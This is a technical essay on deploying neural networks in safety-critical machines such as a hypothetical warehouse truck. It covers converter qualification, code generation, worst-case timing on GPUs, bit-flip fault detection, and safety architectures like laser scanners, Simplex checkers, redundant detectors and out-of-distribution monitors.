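Tool qualification is the work of showing that developers can rely on a tool for a particular purpose. The effort depends on what a fault in the tool could do. For example, a bug in a compiler is more likely to affect the truck's braking than a bug in a text editor. IEC 61508 places a tool in its strictest class, T3, if the tool's output can contribute to the program that runs on the device. A test tool belongs to class T2 because its faults can hide a mistake in the product but cannot create one.

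The converter belongs to T3, since it writes the weights, scales and sometimes code that the truck runs. Its developers therefore need evidence that it follows its specification, or other measures that would catch its errors. Showing that it follows its specification is difficult because a precise one may not exist. David and colleagues explain that many training operations have no clear definition beyond their code and tests. A thorough back-to-back test is more practical. The script that compares the outputs would itself be a T2 tool. The evidence applies to one version of the converter with particular settings, so developers must repeat the test after an update.

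Engineers can also rely less on the converter. *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (2026) describes a network that estimates a helicopter's weight. Its developers use ONNX to pass on the trained network's description. They then design the algorithm again in Scade, a modelling tool for safety-critical software, and extract the weights with a short script. This keeps the structure under the engineers' control but takes more manual work than automatic conversion.

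### Simple code that engineers can trace

A code generator produces a separate program for each network, unlike a general-purpose runtime. ACETONE, a generator for aircraft software, turns a trained network into plain C code. Aït-Aïssa, Carle and colleagues explain in *Extension of ACETONE C code generator for multi-core architectures* (2026) that each layer becomes its own piece of sequential code. The results should match the training framework's apart from small numerical errors, and engineers can calculate an upper limit on the running time.

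With code like this, an assessor can trace a layer from the network's description to a particular C function and its test, although this does not show that the network recognises people. Reviews and coding rules also become more useful because the code contains only what the network needs.

ACETONE supports only networks in which data flow straight from input to output, such as ordinary image classifiers. Its simple code may also be too slow. In David and colleagues' measurements of a different runtime, Arm's optimised routines would have met the truck's 100-millisecond deadline, but the plain ones would not. ACETONE's readable code could have the same problem. Aït-Aïssa and colleagues extended ACETONE to divide the layers among several processor cores, which helps only if parts of the network can run at the same time. If the network is a single chain of layers, the user must first split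 it into parallel branches, because ACETONE does not do this.

A generator also needs an unambiguous description of the network. ONNX defines the operations, but not always precisely enough for two engineers to write equivalent programs from it alone. A working group called SONNX (Safe ONNX) is developing a stricter version, or profile, for safety-critical systems. Jenn's 2026 conference talk, *SONNX*, describes the aim as meeting industrial and safety requirements without departing from the ONNX standard. The group's members include Airbus, Thales and several research institutes.

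In Critical Software's *Dependable AI*, a member company reports that two papers on the group's initial results were accepted at conferences in 2026, one on individual operations and one on whole graphs. The code for the first, *Verified Tensor Operators for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, covers a selection of operations. Each has a description in words, a mathematical definition and a lower-level implementation, with a computer-checked proof that the implementation matches the definition. A tool then extracts C code from the implementation.

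Critical Software suggests using this code as a test oracle for faster kernels. The truck's engineers could run a verified convolution and the chip maker's optimised one on the same numbers, and any difference beyond the permitted rounding would suggest an error in the optimised kernel. They would still need a trustworthy way to get the trained network into and out of the SONNX format. According to the helicopter paper, the profile's practical value depends on qualified tools for import, export and code generation.

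## Timing limits and hardware faults on the device

The back-to-back test compares only scores, so the converted network can pass even if a kneeling worker's score arrives half a second late. *Architectural Isolation as a Timing Safety Primitive for Edge AI Medical Devices* (2026) treats correct output and on-time output as separate properties, and proposes that makers of medical software measure both before release. The back-to-back test also can't detect hardware faults that occur after it runs. For example, a stray particle may change a number during a calculation months later.

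### From the camera to the brake

Of the 300 milliseconds that the truck's developers allowed before the brakes take effect, 100 were for the network. In practice, the network has to share them with the camera and the surrounding code. The figures below are invented, apart from the 51 milliseconds that David and colleagues measured for their faster person detector:

| Stage | Time (ms) | Distance at 1.5 m/s (cm) |
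|---|---|---|
| Wait for the next picture | 100 | 15.0 |
| Exposure and transfer | 20 | 3.0 |
| Resizing | 10 | 1.5 |
| Network | 51 | 7.7 |
| Threshold and stop request | 4 | 0.6 |
| Spare | 15 | 2.2 |
| Brakes take effect | 100 | 15.0 |
| Braking to a halt | | 75.0 |
| Total | 300 before braking | 120.0 |

Delays can accumulate when pictures arrive faster than the network processes them. Suppose the camera delivers a picture every 100 milliseconds, the network takes 250 milliseconds to process each one, and the software puts new pictures in a queue. Each picture then waits 150 milliseconds longer than the one before. The eleventh waits 1.5 seconds, during which the truck travels 2.25 metres, further than the required detection distance.

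The software should therefore discard old pictures and process the newest. A watchdog, a separate timer, can stop the truck when no fresh score arrives in time. This makes delays less dangerous, but they still cause needless stops, so the developers have to make them rare.

### The longest possible running time

A program's worst-case execution time is the longest it can take on a given chip, for any input and any state of the hardware. Hand-written programs often take longer on some inputs because their loops repeat more. A neural network's execution time seems easier to bound, because the network performs the same number of multiplications for every picture. On a simple microcontroller that runs one program, engineers can calculate the bound by adding up the clock cycles of every instruction.

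On a larger chip, the same calculation can take very different amounts of time from run to run. *Formal description of ML models for unambiguous implementation* reports timings from ten runs of generated code, with fixed loops and no "if" statements, on an NVIDIA graphics processor (GPU). The first layer took between 323 and 327 microseconds, but the whole network took between 16 and 54 milliseconds.

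Much of the variation in a network's running time comes from memory. A processor keeps recently used data in a cache, a small and fast memory, and takes much longer to fetch anything else from main memory. Other programs can push the network's weights out of a shared cache or occupy the connection to main memory. Running time also depends on the order in which a GPU schedules its work, and the chip may slow its clock to save power.

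To calculate a timing limit, engineers need to know how the hardware works, and chip makers often keep this secret. Griffin and Lesage (2017) point out that this secrecy rules out analyses that require a full understanding of the hardware. Closed-source drivers add another component that only the company that makes them can analyse.

A lecture, TU Darmstadt's *Non Functional Requirements* (2020), compares measured times with static bounds for a small program on a processor with several cores. A static bound comes from analysing the program and a model of the chip without running anything:

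| Method | Other cores | Time (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| Measured | idle | 610 |
| Static bound | idle | 628 |
| Measured | active | 750 |
| Static bound | interfering as much as possible | 4,571 |

The static bound is only 3% above the measured time when the other cores are idle. When they are active, the true worst case is between the measured 750 milliseconds and the static bound of 4,571 milliseconds. The measurement may have missed the worst case. The static bound is safe, but it exceeds the program's deadline.

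Probabilistic bounds are a compromise. Engineers measure many runs, fit a curve to the slowest ones and extend it to estimate rarer delays. They might find that a picture has at most a one-in-a-million chance of taking longer than 90 milliseconds. The truck processes 36,000 pictures an hour, so that would still allow one late picture about every 28 hours.

The fit is valid only if all the slow runs follow the same statistical pattern. If 99% of runs take about 10 milliseconds and 1% take about 20 because another program is active, a curve fitted to the mixture can give too low a bound. In *Detecting Low-Density Mixtures in High-Quantile Tails for pWCET Estimation*, Manau, Vilardell and colleagues looked for this problem on the processor cores of an NVIDIA AGX Orin, a powerful embedded computer. They timed 2,790 random combinations of short routines, such as matrix multiplication.

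Only 39 combinations passed the usual statistical checks. Of these, 5 showed one consistent pattern in the slowest runs, 25 had a second pattern with enough slow runs to fit separately, and 9 needed more measurements. The combinations used short routines rather than complete networks, but the results show that the preconditions may seldom hold on such a chip.

### Interference from other software

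MASTECS (2021), a project on timing analysis for multicore processors, ran the YOLO object detector while up to seven other cores constantly accessed a shared cache. In the worst case, this traffic cut the frame rate by a factor of almost ten. If the truck's network took 510 milliseconds per picture instead of 51, the truck might wait 1,020 milliseconds for it to process the previous picture and then the one that shows the person. The truck would travel 1.53 metres in that time and need another 0.75 metres to brake, so it would hit someone 2 metres away.

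The cache traffic in that experiment was deliberately heavy. In *Performance Isolation for Inference Processes in Edge GPU Systems*, Martín, Flich and Hernández (2026) studied a more ordinary case, two networks on one GPU. They first found the highest rate at which each network, running alone, processed every image on time. Then they started a second copy, raised its rate step by step and counted how many of the first copy's results were late.

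Two copies of a neural network ran on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small NVIDIA board, with half of the GPU's eight computing units reserved for each copy, but results still arrived late. Together the copies drew about 20 watts, the board's limit, and the GPU's clock fell to about half its maximum. On a larger board with a 50-watt limit, the same division into groups of four units nearly eliminated late results.

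On the smaller board, the division also cut the highest safe rate for the network MobileNetV2 from 134 to 79 pictures per second. That is still far more than the truck's ten, and a product that runs well below its limit should have fewer late results than these tests did.

*GPU-resident Execution for Timing-predictable Sensor Processing Systems* (2026) reports that the program that starts the GPU's work had rare, long delays caused by the shared operating system, driver and memory, even with a processor core reserved for it. When the GPU controlled its own work instead, the running times of three image networks varied 1.4 to 2.4 times less, over 50,000 measured runs per configuration.

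Lesage, Boniol and Pagetti (2024), in *COOK Access Control on an embedded Volta GPU*, reduced timing variation by letting only one operation use the GPU at a time. The other programs have to wait, so the truck's developers would need to count that wait toward their time limit.

Timing measurements can be wrong. In *Architecture Dependent Temporal Observability Under Deployment Interference in Edge Inference Systems* (2026), a network on the processor of a Jetson Orin Nano took about 80 to 250 milliseconds per run. A separate instrument timed the runs through electrical pulses. The pulse that marked the start of a recording had a length in the same range, so the analysis software mistook some slow runs for markers and matched the others incorrectly. The summary figures did not reveal the mistake.

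*Compute Regeneration through Re-Productization* (2026) describes a service robot whose old records showed a 208-fold rise in timing error under AI load, from 0.24 to 49.93 milliseconds, but the raw data were missing. New runs on a restored system did not reproduce this rise. The error was 0.093 to 0.480 milliseconds without the load and 0.095 to 0.104 milliseconds with it. The truck's developers should therefore keep every timing measurement as well as the maximum.

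### Keeping safety software separate

The truck's chip may also run a display, a map and the software for wireless updates. Developers must keep these programs from overwriting the safety software's memory or taking its processor time. *RISC-V Functional Safety for Autonomous Automotive Systems* (Andreasyan, Struve and colleagues, 2026) describes the same need in cars, where braking and entertainment software can share hardware.

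Memory protection hardware blocks a program from accessing memory outside its own area. Reserved time slots help keep programs from delaying each other, but programs on different cores still compete for caches and main memory. Griffin and Lesage warn that even dividing a cache between programs may not isolate their timing as expected.

Many chip makers therefore add a safety island, a group of simpler processor cores with their own protection. NVIDIA lists four pairs of such cores on its Orin chip for cars. The two cores in each pair run in lockstep, carrying out the same instructions while hardware compares their results. The island meets ASIL D, the strictest automotive safety level, but the chip as a whole meets ASIL B. On the truck, the island could run the watchdog and the stop request while the network runs on the GPU.

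Some industrial products already run safety software and neural networks on the same chip. NVIDIA's *Runtime Profile* describes a forklift safety function that uses three cameras and shares one IGX Thor computer with the networks that process the pictures. The safety software used an average of 0.54% of the processor's capacity, and all software together used 31%. NVIDIA presents the figures as indicative, "not as guaranteed limits". Occasional long delays are possible even with a low average, and the test ran with the clocks held at their maximum.

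SAFEXPLAIN, a European research project that began in 2022, worked on this problem for cars, trains and spacecraft. According to CORDIS's *Safe and Explainable Critical Embedded Systems Based on AI*, by March 2024 the project had analysed NVIDIA's Orin platform, chosen suitable configurations and moved its three case studies onto it. The report describes this work only as a basis for real-time guarantees. Manau and colleagues' timing study, which the project funded, shows why such guarantees are hard to obtain.

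AIKO, the partner responsible for the space case, later ran its system on an AGX Orin. The system uses camera images to estimate the position and orientation of a satellite that a spacecraft is approaching. This shows that developers can build such a system on the platform, but not how long the system could take in the worst case.

### What one flipped bit does

A high-energy particle can flip a bit, changing a stored 0 to 1 or the reverse, without damaging the chip permanently. The effect depends on which bit it is. Suppose an 8-bit weight has the integer value 5 and a scale of 0.01, so it stands for 0.05. A 32-bit floating-point weight instead consists of a sign, an exponent E and a fraction f, and a positive weight has the value 2^(E−127) × (1 + f). For a weight of 0.5, E is 126 and f is 0:

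| Weight | Flipped bit | New value |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit, 0.05 | lowest | 0.04 |
| 8-bit, 0.05 | second highest | 0.69 |
| 8-bit, 0.05 | highest (sign) | −1.23 |
| Floating point, 0.5 | lowest in the fraction | 0.50000006 |
| Floating point, 0.5 | second highest in the exponent | 2.7 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| Floating point, 0.5 | highest in the exponent | 1.7 × 10³⁸ |

With a scale of 0.01, an 8-bit weight always stays between −1.28 and 1.27, which limits the damage a flipped bit can do. However, a chip usually adds up the products of 8-bit numbers in a 32-bit integer, where one flipped bit can change the sum by more than a billion.

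A fault's location also determines how long its effects last. A fault in one multiplication affects a single picture, and the truck still has enough time to stop if the software misses a person in one picture. A flipped bit in a stored weight affects every picture until the software reloads the model, so the software could miss a person throughout the truck's approach.

### Fault-injection experiments

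Engineers cannot wait for particles to strike, so they flip bits on purpose and observe the result. In *Understanding Error Propagation in Deep Learning Neural Network (DNN) Accelerators and Applications* (2017), Li, Hari and colleagues did this with four image classifiers in a simulated accelerator, a chip designed to run neural networks. They flipped one random bit per run, in either the calculating circuits or the memories beside them, and did 3,000 runs for each hardware component.

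An error counted as critical if it changed the network's top answer. In one case, a flipped bit made the network classify a truck as a bird. Stricter and looser definitions, such as a change of more than 10% in the top answer's confidence, gave similar results for classifiers with 1,000 classes.

Most critical errors came from the high-order bits. In the exponent, flips from 0 to 1 were worse than flips from 1 to 0 because they create huge numbers rather than tiny ones, as the table of weights shows. Li and colleagues also estimated that an unprotected accelerator could exceed the limit of 10 failures per billion hours for a car's main chip by orders of magnitude.

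*Understanding Error Propagation in Deep-Learning Neural Networks Accelerators and Applications* (Li, Hari and colleagues, 2025) collects later results from the same team. In six classifiers that use 8-bit numbers, between 0.15% and 0.8% of injected faults changed the answer. Networks therefore mask most faults. A corrupted value may have little influence on the final score, or a later layer may replace it with zero.

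Such percentages depend on the faults the researchers choose to inject. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) describes a detailed simulation of a GPU's logic circuits that took more than three million simulator hours. Single-bit flips made up a minority of the bit-flip errors, and other faults turned results into zero, infinity or an invalid number. Experiments that flip one bit at a time therefore omit many of the errors that hardware faults can cause.

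Simulating bit flips in weights also misses faults in the circuits that control a program's execution. *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2* (2026) gives the example of a bit flip in a program counter, the register that holds the next instruction's address. The chip may then skip part of the network or stop responding. A watchdog timer would catch a chip that stops responding but might miss one that skips part of the network.

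### Detecting and correcting faults

Range limiting works because the most damaging faults create extreme values. Developers run the network on normal pictures and record the lowest and highest output of each layer. If a layer's outputs stay between 0 and 12 in these runs, a value of 10³⁸ must come from a fault. Li and colleagues' detector, which allowed a 10% margin for unfamiliar pictures, caught 92.5% of the faults that would have changed the answer.

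Ranger, a tool from *A Low-cost Fault Corrector for Deep Neural Networks through Range Restriction* (2020), restricts outlying values to the normal range instead of raising an alarm. In six classifiers, this reduced the share of faults that caused critical errors from 14.92% to 0.44%. In two steering networks, where an output can be slightly or badly wrong, the share fell from 23.76% to 2.49%. Ranger did not reduce accuracy, and it added negligible memory use and running time. But it does not correct a fault that changes a value from 3 to 9 if 9 is within the normal range. Range limiting probably helps less in 8-bit networks, since their number format already excludes extreme values between layers.

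Checksums can find smaller errors in matrix multiplication, which accounts for most of a network's work. Suppose the chip multiplies two matrices:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Expected row sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 19 | 22 | 41 |
| Row 2 | 43 | 50 | 93 |
| Expected column sum | 62 | 72 | |

The chip can calculate the expected row and column sums from the two original matrices with much less work than the full multiplication. If a fault changes 50 to 54 in the product, the second row adds up to 97 instead of 93 and the second column to 76 instead of 72, which identifies the wrong entry. The method misses faults that leave every sum unchanged, for example when they change the four entries from 19, 22, 43 and 50 to 23, 18, 39 and 54.

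*Syndrome Decoding for Silent Data Corruption in Quantized Integer GPU Arithmetic* (Napolean, Srivastava and Periathambi, 2026) avoids this by multiplying the entries by random factors before adding them, so that errors almost never cancel. The method detected every injected fault on an NVIDIA H100, a data-centre GPU. It added 49% to the time for multiplying matrices with 16,384 rows and columns, and 11% for matrices four times as wide. The percentage falls for larger matrices because multiplication time grows faster than checking time, so it might be high for the small matrices in a truck's network.

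In the same experiments, flipping one high-order bit in a 32-bit sum changed a medical language model's text for 85% of the questions it had otherwise answered correctly. The protection eliminated all the observed silent errors but reduced the model's throughput by 30%. The truck's detector may be less sensitive than a language model, which produces text word by word, so an early error can affect everything after it.

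Duplicated execution runs the network twice and compares the results. It detects any fault that changes only one result, but it doubles the computing time or the hardware. On the truck's chip, two runs in a row would miss the deadline. Both runs would also use the same corrupted weight or permanently damaged circuit, so the comparison could miss the fault. A third run allows a majority vote but triples the computing time or the hardware. SAFEXPLAIN's publications listed by CORDIS include work on making duplicate and triplicate runs different, so that one fault is less likely to affect them all in the same way.

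Chip designers can protect individual circuits with less overhead. According to Li and colleagues' 2025 paper, triplicating the latches, which each hold one bit during a calculation, makes their failures a million times rarer but takes 3.5 times the area. Giving the strongest protection only to the most sensitive bits made failures 100 times rarer and added about 20% to the latch area.

Memory error correction (ECC) protects the stored weights. A common version adds 8 check bits to every 64 bits of data, which takes 12.5% more memory. It corrects any single flipped bit in each group and detects any two, but may miss three or more. ECC does not protect calculations. Napolean and colleagues point out that the circuits that add up 8-bit products on the H100 have no such check, so the GPU can store a wrong sum in memory as if it were correct.

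### Random faults and the safety standards

Random hardware faults fit the standards better than learned errors because engineers can estimate how often they occur and measure what share a safeguard detects. Suppose the truck's chip has 2,000 calculation faults per billion hours, and 0.25% of them change the network's decision. That makes 5 wrong decisions per billion hours, well below the SIL 2 limit of 1,000 dangerous failures, and a check that detects 90% of them would reduce that to 0.5. Engineers have no comparable component data for a network that misses kneeling workers, and running the same network again would repeat the mistake.

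The fit is still imperfect because engineers know whether a failed relay is stuck open or closed, whereas the effect of a flipped bit depends on the network's weights and the picture. A fault that leaves a score of 0.95 above the threshold might push a kneeling worker's score below it, from 0.61 to 0.59. Developers therefore need to measure the 0.25% figure on pictures near the threshold as well as easy ones, using the version of the network that the truck runs, and repeat the experiment after retraining.

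A hardware fault can also make a network produce a plausible wrong answer. A person-detection score of 0.2 looks the same whether the aisle is empty or a fault has hidden a person, and the chip reports no error. If the truck saves its input pictures, engineers can look for such faults afterwards by repeating the calculation on the same truck. If the log shows a score of 0.2 but the repeated calculation gives 0.7 for the same picture, the weights and the conversion are unlikely causes, and a temporary hardware fault is a serious possibility.

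## Monitors and architectures that limit what a wrong output can do

Testing, repair and hardware protection make wrong scores rarer, but some will remain. Engineers therefore also design the rest of the truck so that a wrong score is unlikely to injure anyone.

### A laser scanner beside the network

The camera truck can also carry a safety laser scanner that stops the truck when anything is inside a fixed protective field. The network cannot prevent this stop.

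TÜV SÜD's certificate for one such scanner, the PSENscan, lists a maximum range of 3.0 or 5.5 metres, a minimum response time of 62 milliseconds, SIL 2 and performance level d. At full speed, the truck would travel 9 centimetres during that response time, another 15 before the brakes take effect and 75 more while braking. The total is about 1 metre, well within the scanner's range.

The network can still slow the truck early for a person 4 metres away, or help it steer around them. If the network misses the person, the truck drives on until the scanner stops it abruptly. If it detects someone who is not there, the truck slows unnecessarily. The developers no longer need 15 million encounters without a failure to justify the network, because the scanner protects the people in the aisle.

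Many scanners measure only in one horizontal plane near the floor, so they can miss an arm or an overhanging load above that plane. Scanners also stop the truck for an empty box just as they would for a person.

### A simple checker that can overrule the network

The Simplex architecture, from control engineering, pairs a complex controller that is hard to verify with a simple one that engineers can check thoroughly. A checker monitors the machine and switches to the simple controller before the machine reaches a state in which that controller could no longer keep it safe.

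Suppose a network chooses the truck's speed, v. The simple controller only brakes, at 1.5 metres per second squared, which gives a braking distance of v²/3. If the scanner and brakes together take 0.2 seconds to respond, the truck needs this much space to stop:

0.2v + v²/3

The checker compares the truck's stopping distance with the distance to the nearest object that the scanner measures. At 1.5 metres per second, the truck needs 1.05 metres to stop. If the nearest object is 0.6 metres away, the highest permitted speed is about 1.07 metres per second, and the checker brakes if the truck is going faster. Even if the network's weights were corrupted, the truck could still stop for a stationary object that the scanner detects. A real checker would need a margin for people who walk towards the truck.

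In *KoARob*, Bermuth, Poeppel and Reif describe a similar checker for a robot that hands parcels to a worker. The checker divides the space into 5-centimetre cubes, marks those that the robot occupies and those within a safety distance of the worker's body, and stops the robot if any cube has both marks. It also stops the robot if the position data for either the robot or the worker is out of date. The check takes 1 to 3 milliseconds on a Raspberry Pi 4.

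However, this checker gets the worker's position from neural networks, so it cannot keep the robot away from a worker whom all the networks miss. The truck's checker avoids this weakness because it gets its distance measurement from the scanner.

### Checks over time and between sensors

A plausibility check compares an output with what is physically possible. In *Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments*, Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues (2026) assume a maximum walking speed of 1.6 metres per second. If the truck's path is 0.8 metres wide, a worker in the middle needs at least 0.25 seconds to leave it. If the network detects this worker in one picture but not in the next, 0.1 seconds later, one of the answers must be wrong. The software can then keep the stop request active. This helps with brief misses, but not with a worker whom the network never detects.

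Kurzidem and colleagues are developing a system that stops a robot arm when a person comes near, but lets it continue when a driverless vehicle does. They tested their detector on 2,520 frames, which included difficult cases such as people whose bodies were mostly covered. It missed 1,897 of 7,532 people, or about 25%. They then calculated the chance of missing a person in nine frames in a row:

0.2518⁹ ≈ 4 × 10⁻⁶

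This is below 10⁻⁵, the hourly limit on dangerous failures for performance level b. The researchers add that the calculation holds only if the frames are statistically independent, which is unlikely when someone bends down to tie a shoe or carries a box that hides most of their body. The calculation also compares a chance per nine frames with a limit per hour. If five people an hour approached the robot, the expected rate would be 2 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, above the limit even with independent frames.

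The system therefore also uses a conventional motion detector, which needs no training. It can react to a crouching worker whose posture is unfamiliar to the network, but both could miss someone lying still. Three ceiling cameras reduce the chance that an object hides a person from every view. Kurzidem and colleagues leave evaluating their countermeasures to the next round of development.

### Two networks and their common causes

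Suppose the truck has two person detectors, each of which misses 1 person in 1,000, and stops if either detects someone. If the misses were independent, both detectors would miss the same person only once in a million encounters.

Now suppose that 5% of each network's misses come from glare that washes out the picture for both. These shared misses affect 0.05 × 0.001 of all people, or 50 in a million. The other misses coincide in 0.00095², or about 0.9 in a million. Together the networks miss 51 people in a million, almost all because of glare:

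| Share of misses with a common cause | People missed by both, per million |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1 |
| 1% | 11 |
| 5% | 51 |
| 10% | 101 |
| 60% | 600 |

With a 5% share, halving the independent misses of both networks would only reduce the total from 51 to 50, so shading the loading door would help more.

Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, describe the same effect using the correlation ρ between failures, which is 0 for independent failures and 1 if the networks always fail together. If both have the failure probability p, and p is small, the chance that both fail is approximately:

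ρp + p²

They measured the correlation ρ for pairs of small networks that classified handwritten letters or photographs. When both networks had the same training data and design, ρ was 0.71 for the letters and 0.73 for the photographs. Separate training data reduced it to about 0.58 and 0.65, while changing only the design had almost no effect. If ρ were 0.6, adding a second network to the truck would reduce missed people from 1,000 to about 600 per million.

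These networks got 9% to 34% of the images wrong, so the correlations may not apply to a detector that rarely fails. But developers cannot assume a lower correlation without evidence, and Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that demonstrating one takes about as much data as testing the whole system.

Different designs helped more in a study of object detectors in a driving simulator. Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, counted both missed objects and false detections as errors:

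| Arrangement | Errors common to all versions |
|---|---|
| One detector, one camera | 19.4% |
| Two different detectors, same camera | 9.6% |
| Five different detectors, same camera | 4.4% |
| One detector, five cameras side by side | 9.7% |

If two detectors each had an error rate of 19.4% and failed independently, both would be wrong in only 3.8% of cases. Closely related designs shared more errors than dissimilar ones. Two versions of YOLO were both wrong in 14.5% of cases, compared with 7.1% for FCOS and SSD. These figures are best cases, because they assume that the system picks the right answer whenever at least one version has it.

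*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) tested separate versions of an ordinary program written by AI agents. At least two versions failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the versions failed independently.

A system with several networks also needs a rule for when they disagree. Bermuth and colleagues used three networks of different designs to locate the worker's joints, and tried two rules. The first stops the robot if the networks find different numbers of people or differ too much on where the joints are, which would have happened in 21% of images. The second accepts every position that any network proposes. This avoids those stops, but about 12% of the accepted positions are more than half a metre from any real joint.

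In 1,100 labelled images of ten people, the combined networks detected everyone. Bermuth and colleagues describe this as 100% reliability over a short time and say certification would require much longer tests. Even if all 1,100 images were independent, the true miss rate could be as high as 0.27% at 95% confidence. The slowest network processed only 6.2 sets of images per second on a powerful desktop graphics card, too slow for the truck's ten images per second.

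### Recognising unfamiliar pictures

Out-of-distribution monitors are designed to detect inputs unlike the training data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) explains that they need to catch both sudden changes, such as a lighting failure in a warehouse, and slow ones, such as plants growing around an agricultural robot.

A monitor needs more than the detector's confidence scores. *Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling* (2026) notes that the detection and false-alarm rates at a fixed confidence threshold change in blur, noise or fog. A score of 0.6 may therefore indicate a different likelihood of a correct detection in a dusty aisle than in a clear one.

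One common monitor resembles distance-based surprise adequacy, but runs while the truck is working. Its score s(x) is the distance from the current picture x to the fifth-nearest training picture, measured on the outputs of a layer inside the network. If s(x) exceeds a threshold t, the monitor raises an alarm and the truck stops. The next table shows invented results for 10,000 trips through an aisle, in 100 of which the network misses a person:

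| Threshold t | Misses with an alarm | Misses without an alarm | Needless stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90 | 10 | 1,980 |
| 3 | 60 | 40 | 495 |
| 4 | 20 | 80 | 99 |

With a threshold of 3, the monitor catches 60% of the misses and stops the truck needlessly on 5% of the other trips, so about one stop in nine is justified. If the network missed a person on only one trip in 10,000, the same threshold would cause more than 800 needless stops for each justified one. A network that rarely misses people therefore needs a monitor with very few false alarms, because staff may switch off a monitor that keeps stopping the truck needlessly.

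Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, tested several monitors with a YOLO person detector. Their main test used 2,693 everyday photographs, and another used pictures with rain, snow or fog. They set each monitor's threshold for a false-alarm rate of 5% on ordinary photographs, then measured the share of people that the detector found in the pictures the monitor accepted:

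| Monitor | Ordinary photographs | Rain, snow or fog |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.3% | 66.1% |
| Distance to training pictures | 65.1% | 68.3% |
| New monitor | 84.5% | 71.4% |

The distance monitor, which works like the one described for the truck, hardly helped. It measures how unusual a picture is, and many of the missed people were in pictures that did not look unusual.

Zimmermann and colleagues trained their new monitor to predict misses directly, using pictures labelled by whether the detector had found everyone in them. The monitor compares the detector's internal values with those of DINO, a general-purpose vision network, and raises an alarm if they do not match. It removed more than half of the misses among accepted pictures on ordinary photographs, but only about 16% in bad weather.

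With the new monitor, the detector found an average of 34.2% of the people across six kinds of unfamiliar picture, including bad weather, cartoons and sketches, compared with 29.1% without a monitor. The paper's conclusion gives a figure of 85% for unfamiliar pictures as well, but its own results contradict this. The version of DINO in the monitor has 86 million parameters, far too many for a microcontroller, and the researchers did not measure the delay it causes. Fog and rain resemble some industrial conditions, but none of the tests used factory pictures.

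### A network with a table of its mistakes

For some control networks, engineers can list every mistake in advance. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, did this for two simplified aircraft collision-avoidance systems, one that advises pilots to turn and one that advises them to climb or descend. The networks compress large tables of correct advice that other software had already calculated.

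The researchers divided each input, such as the distance to the other aircraft, into fixed steps. Each combination of steps is one grid point. They trained small networks on all the grid points and compared the networks' answers with the original table. When a network got a point wrong, they stored that point and its correct answer in a second table. Testing on the training data is reasonable here because the networks only have to reproduce a known, finite table.

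In use, the system rounds its inputs to the nearest grid point and looks for that point in the table of mistakes. If it is there, the system gives the stored answer. Otherwise it uses the network's. The networks and this table together form the safety net:

| | Turning | Climbing or descending |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points | 2.2 million | 36.5 million |
| Points the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
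| Memory for the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Memory for the mistakes | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total memory | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

A mebibyte (MiB) is slightly more than a million bytes. Christensen and colleagues compare the totals with at least 4,096 MiB for a system that uses only tables, and with the 512 megabytes of a current flight-management computer. On a workstation processor, computing an answer took 20 microseconds for turning and 46 microseconds for climbing or descending. The aircraft system needs only one answer per second.

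The comparison with 4,096 MiB is generous, because that figure belongs to a much more detailed system. In the simplified turning system, for example, both aircraft always fly at 200 feet per second. Covering the full range of conditions would take about 1.2 billion grid points for each part of the turning system, compared with 53,792 in the study.

At the study's scale, a plain list would be smaller than the safety nets. Each grid point's advice fits in one byte, and its position in the list identifies the point, so the lists would take about 2 MiB and 35 MiB. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a more compact table of mistakes could cut the safety net's total for the climbing and descending system to about 20 MiB, making it smaller than the list. The method has not yet been shown to be useful on full-size tables.

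The safety net guarantees the same advice as the original table at every grid point, however poor the network is. A worse network only lengthens the list of its mistakes. The safety net also reproduces any mistakes in the original table at those points. Between grid points, the system rounds, whereas the original design blends the values of neighbouring points. Engineers need to compile the list with the version of the network that runs on the device, since another chip's arithmetic could change some answers.

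The method could suit CERN's cooling-tower network, because engineers can test every rounded input and get the correct answers from the controller that the network imitates. It cannot work for the truck's camera, because no table of inputs and correct answers exists for pictures of people.

### Whether the network belongs in the safety function

If the network stays outside the safety function, developers can base their safety argument on a scanner with a known failure rate, and retraining the network does not affect that argument. Even Kurzidem and colleagues, who want to use AI to stop a robot arm, assume that the driverless vehicles around it have their own conventional means of stopping for people. The invented truck could also keep its network outside the safety function, because it has to stop for anything in its path and can do so without identifying the object.

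The robot arm must identify objects because it should stop for people but not for vehicles. Bermuth and colleagues want their robot to allow contact with a worker's hands but keep away from the head, and note that systems based only on depth measurements cannot tell the two apart. A car also cannot brake for every object near the road, so SMIRK, a research emergency-braking system, uses a network to recognise pedestrians.

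Factories often have a conventional substitute for AI, but it slows production. Kurzidem and colleagues accept that light barriers and cages protect workers, but object that they restrict what robots can do. This weakens the claim that a factory has no alternative to AI, although a company may give up the shared workspace if a barrier stops production too often.

Conventional sensors are also improving. TÜV Rheinland's *First-ever Certification of a Safety Laser Scanner for Outdoor Use* describes a scanner for places with fog, rain or snow. Robotics and Automation News (2023) reported on a 3D safety camera from the sensor maker SICK with a safety range of 2 metres. It is suitable for performance level c, one level below what the truck needs. Such sensors make a network unnecessary in more places, but not where the machine has to recognise what it has detected.

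### What certificates for sensors cover

A certificate applies to a particular safety function, and the details of that function matter as much as the certified level. exida's *EC Type-Examination Certificate* (2026), for a 3D ultrasonic sensor from the Norwegian company Sonair, covers the detection of people, body parts or hazardous objects above a minimum size in a protective zone. When the sensor detects one, the machine must enter or stay in a safe state. The certificate lists performance level d and a systematic capability of 2, which means the development process was rigorous enough for SIL 2. All About Industries reports a probability of dangerous failure below 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour.

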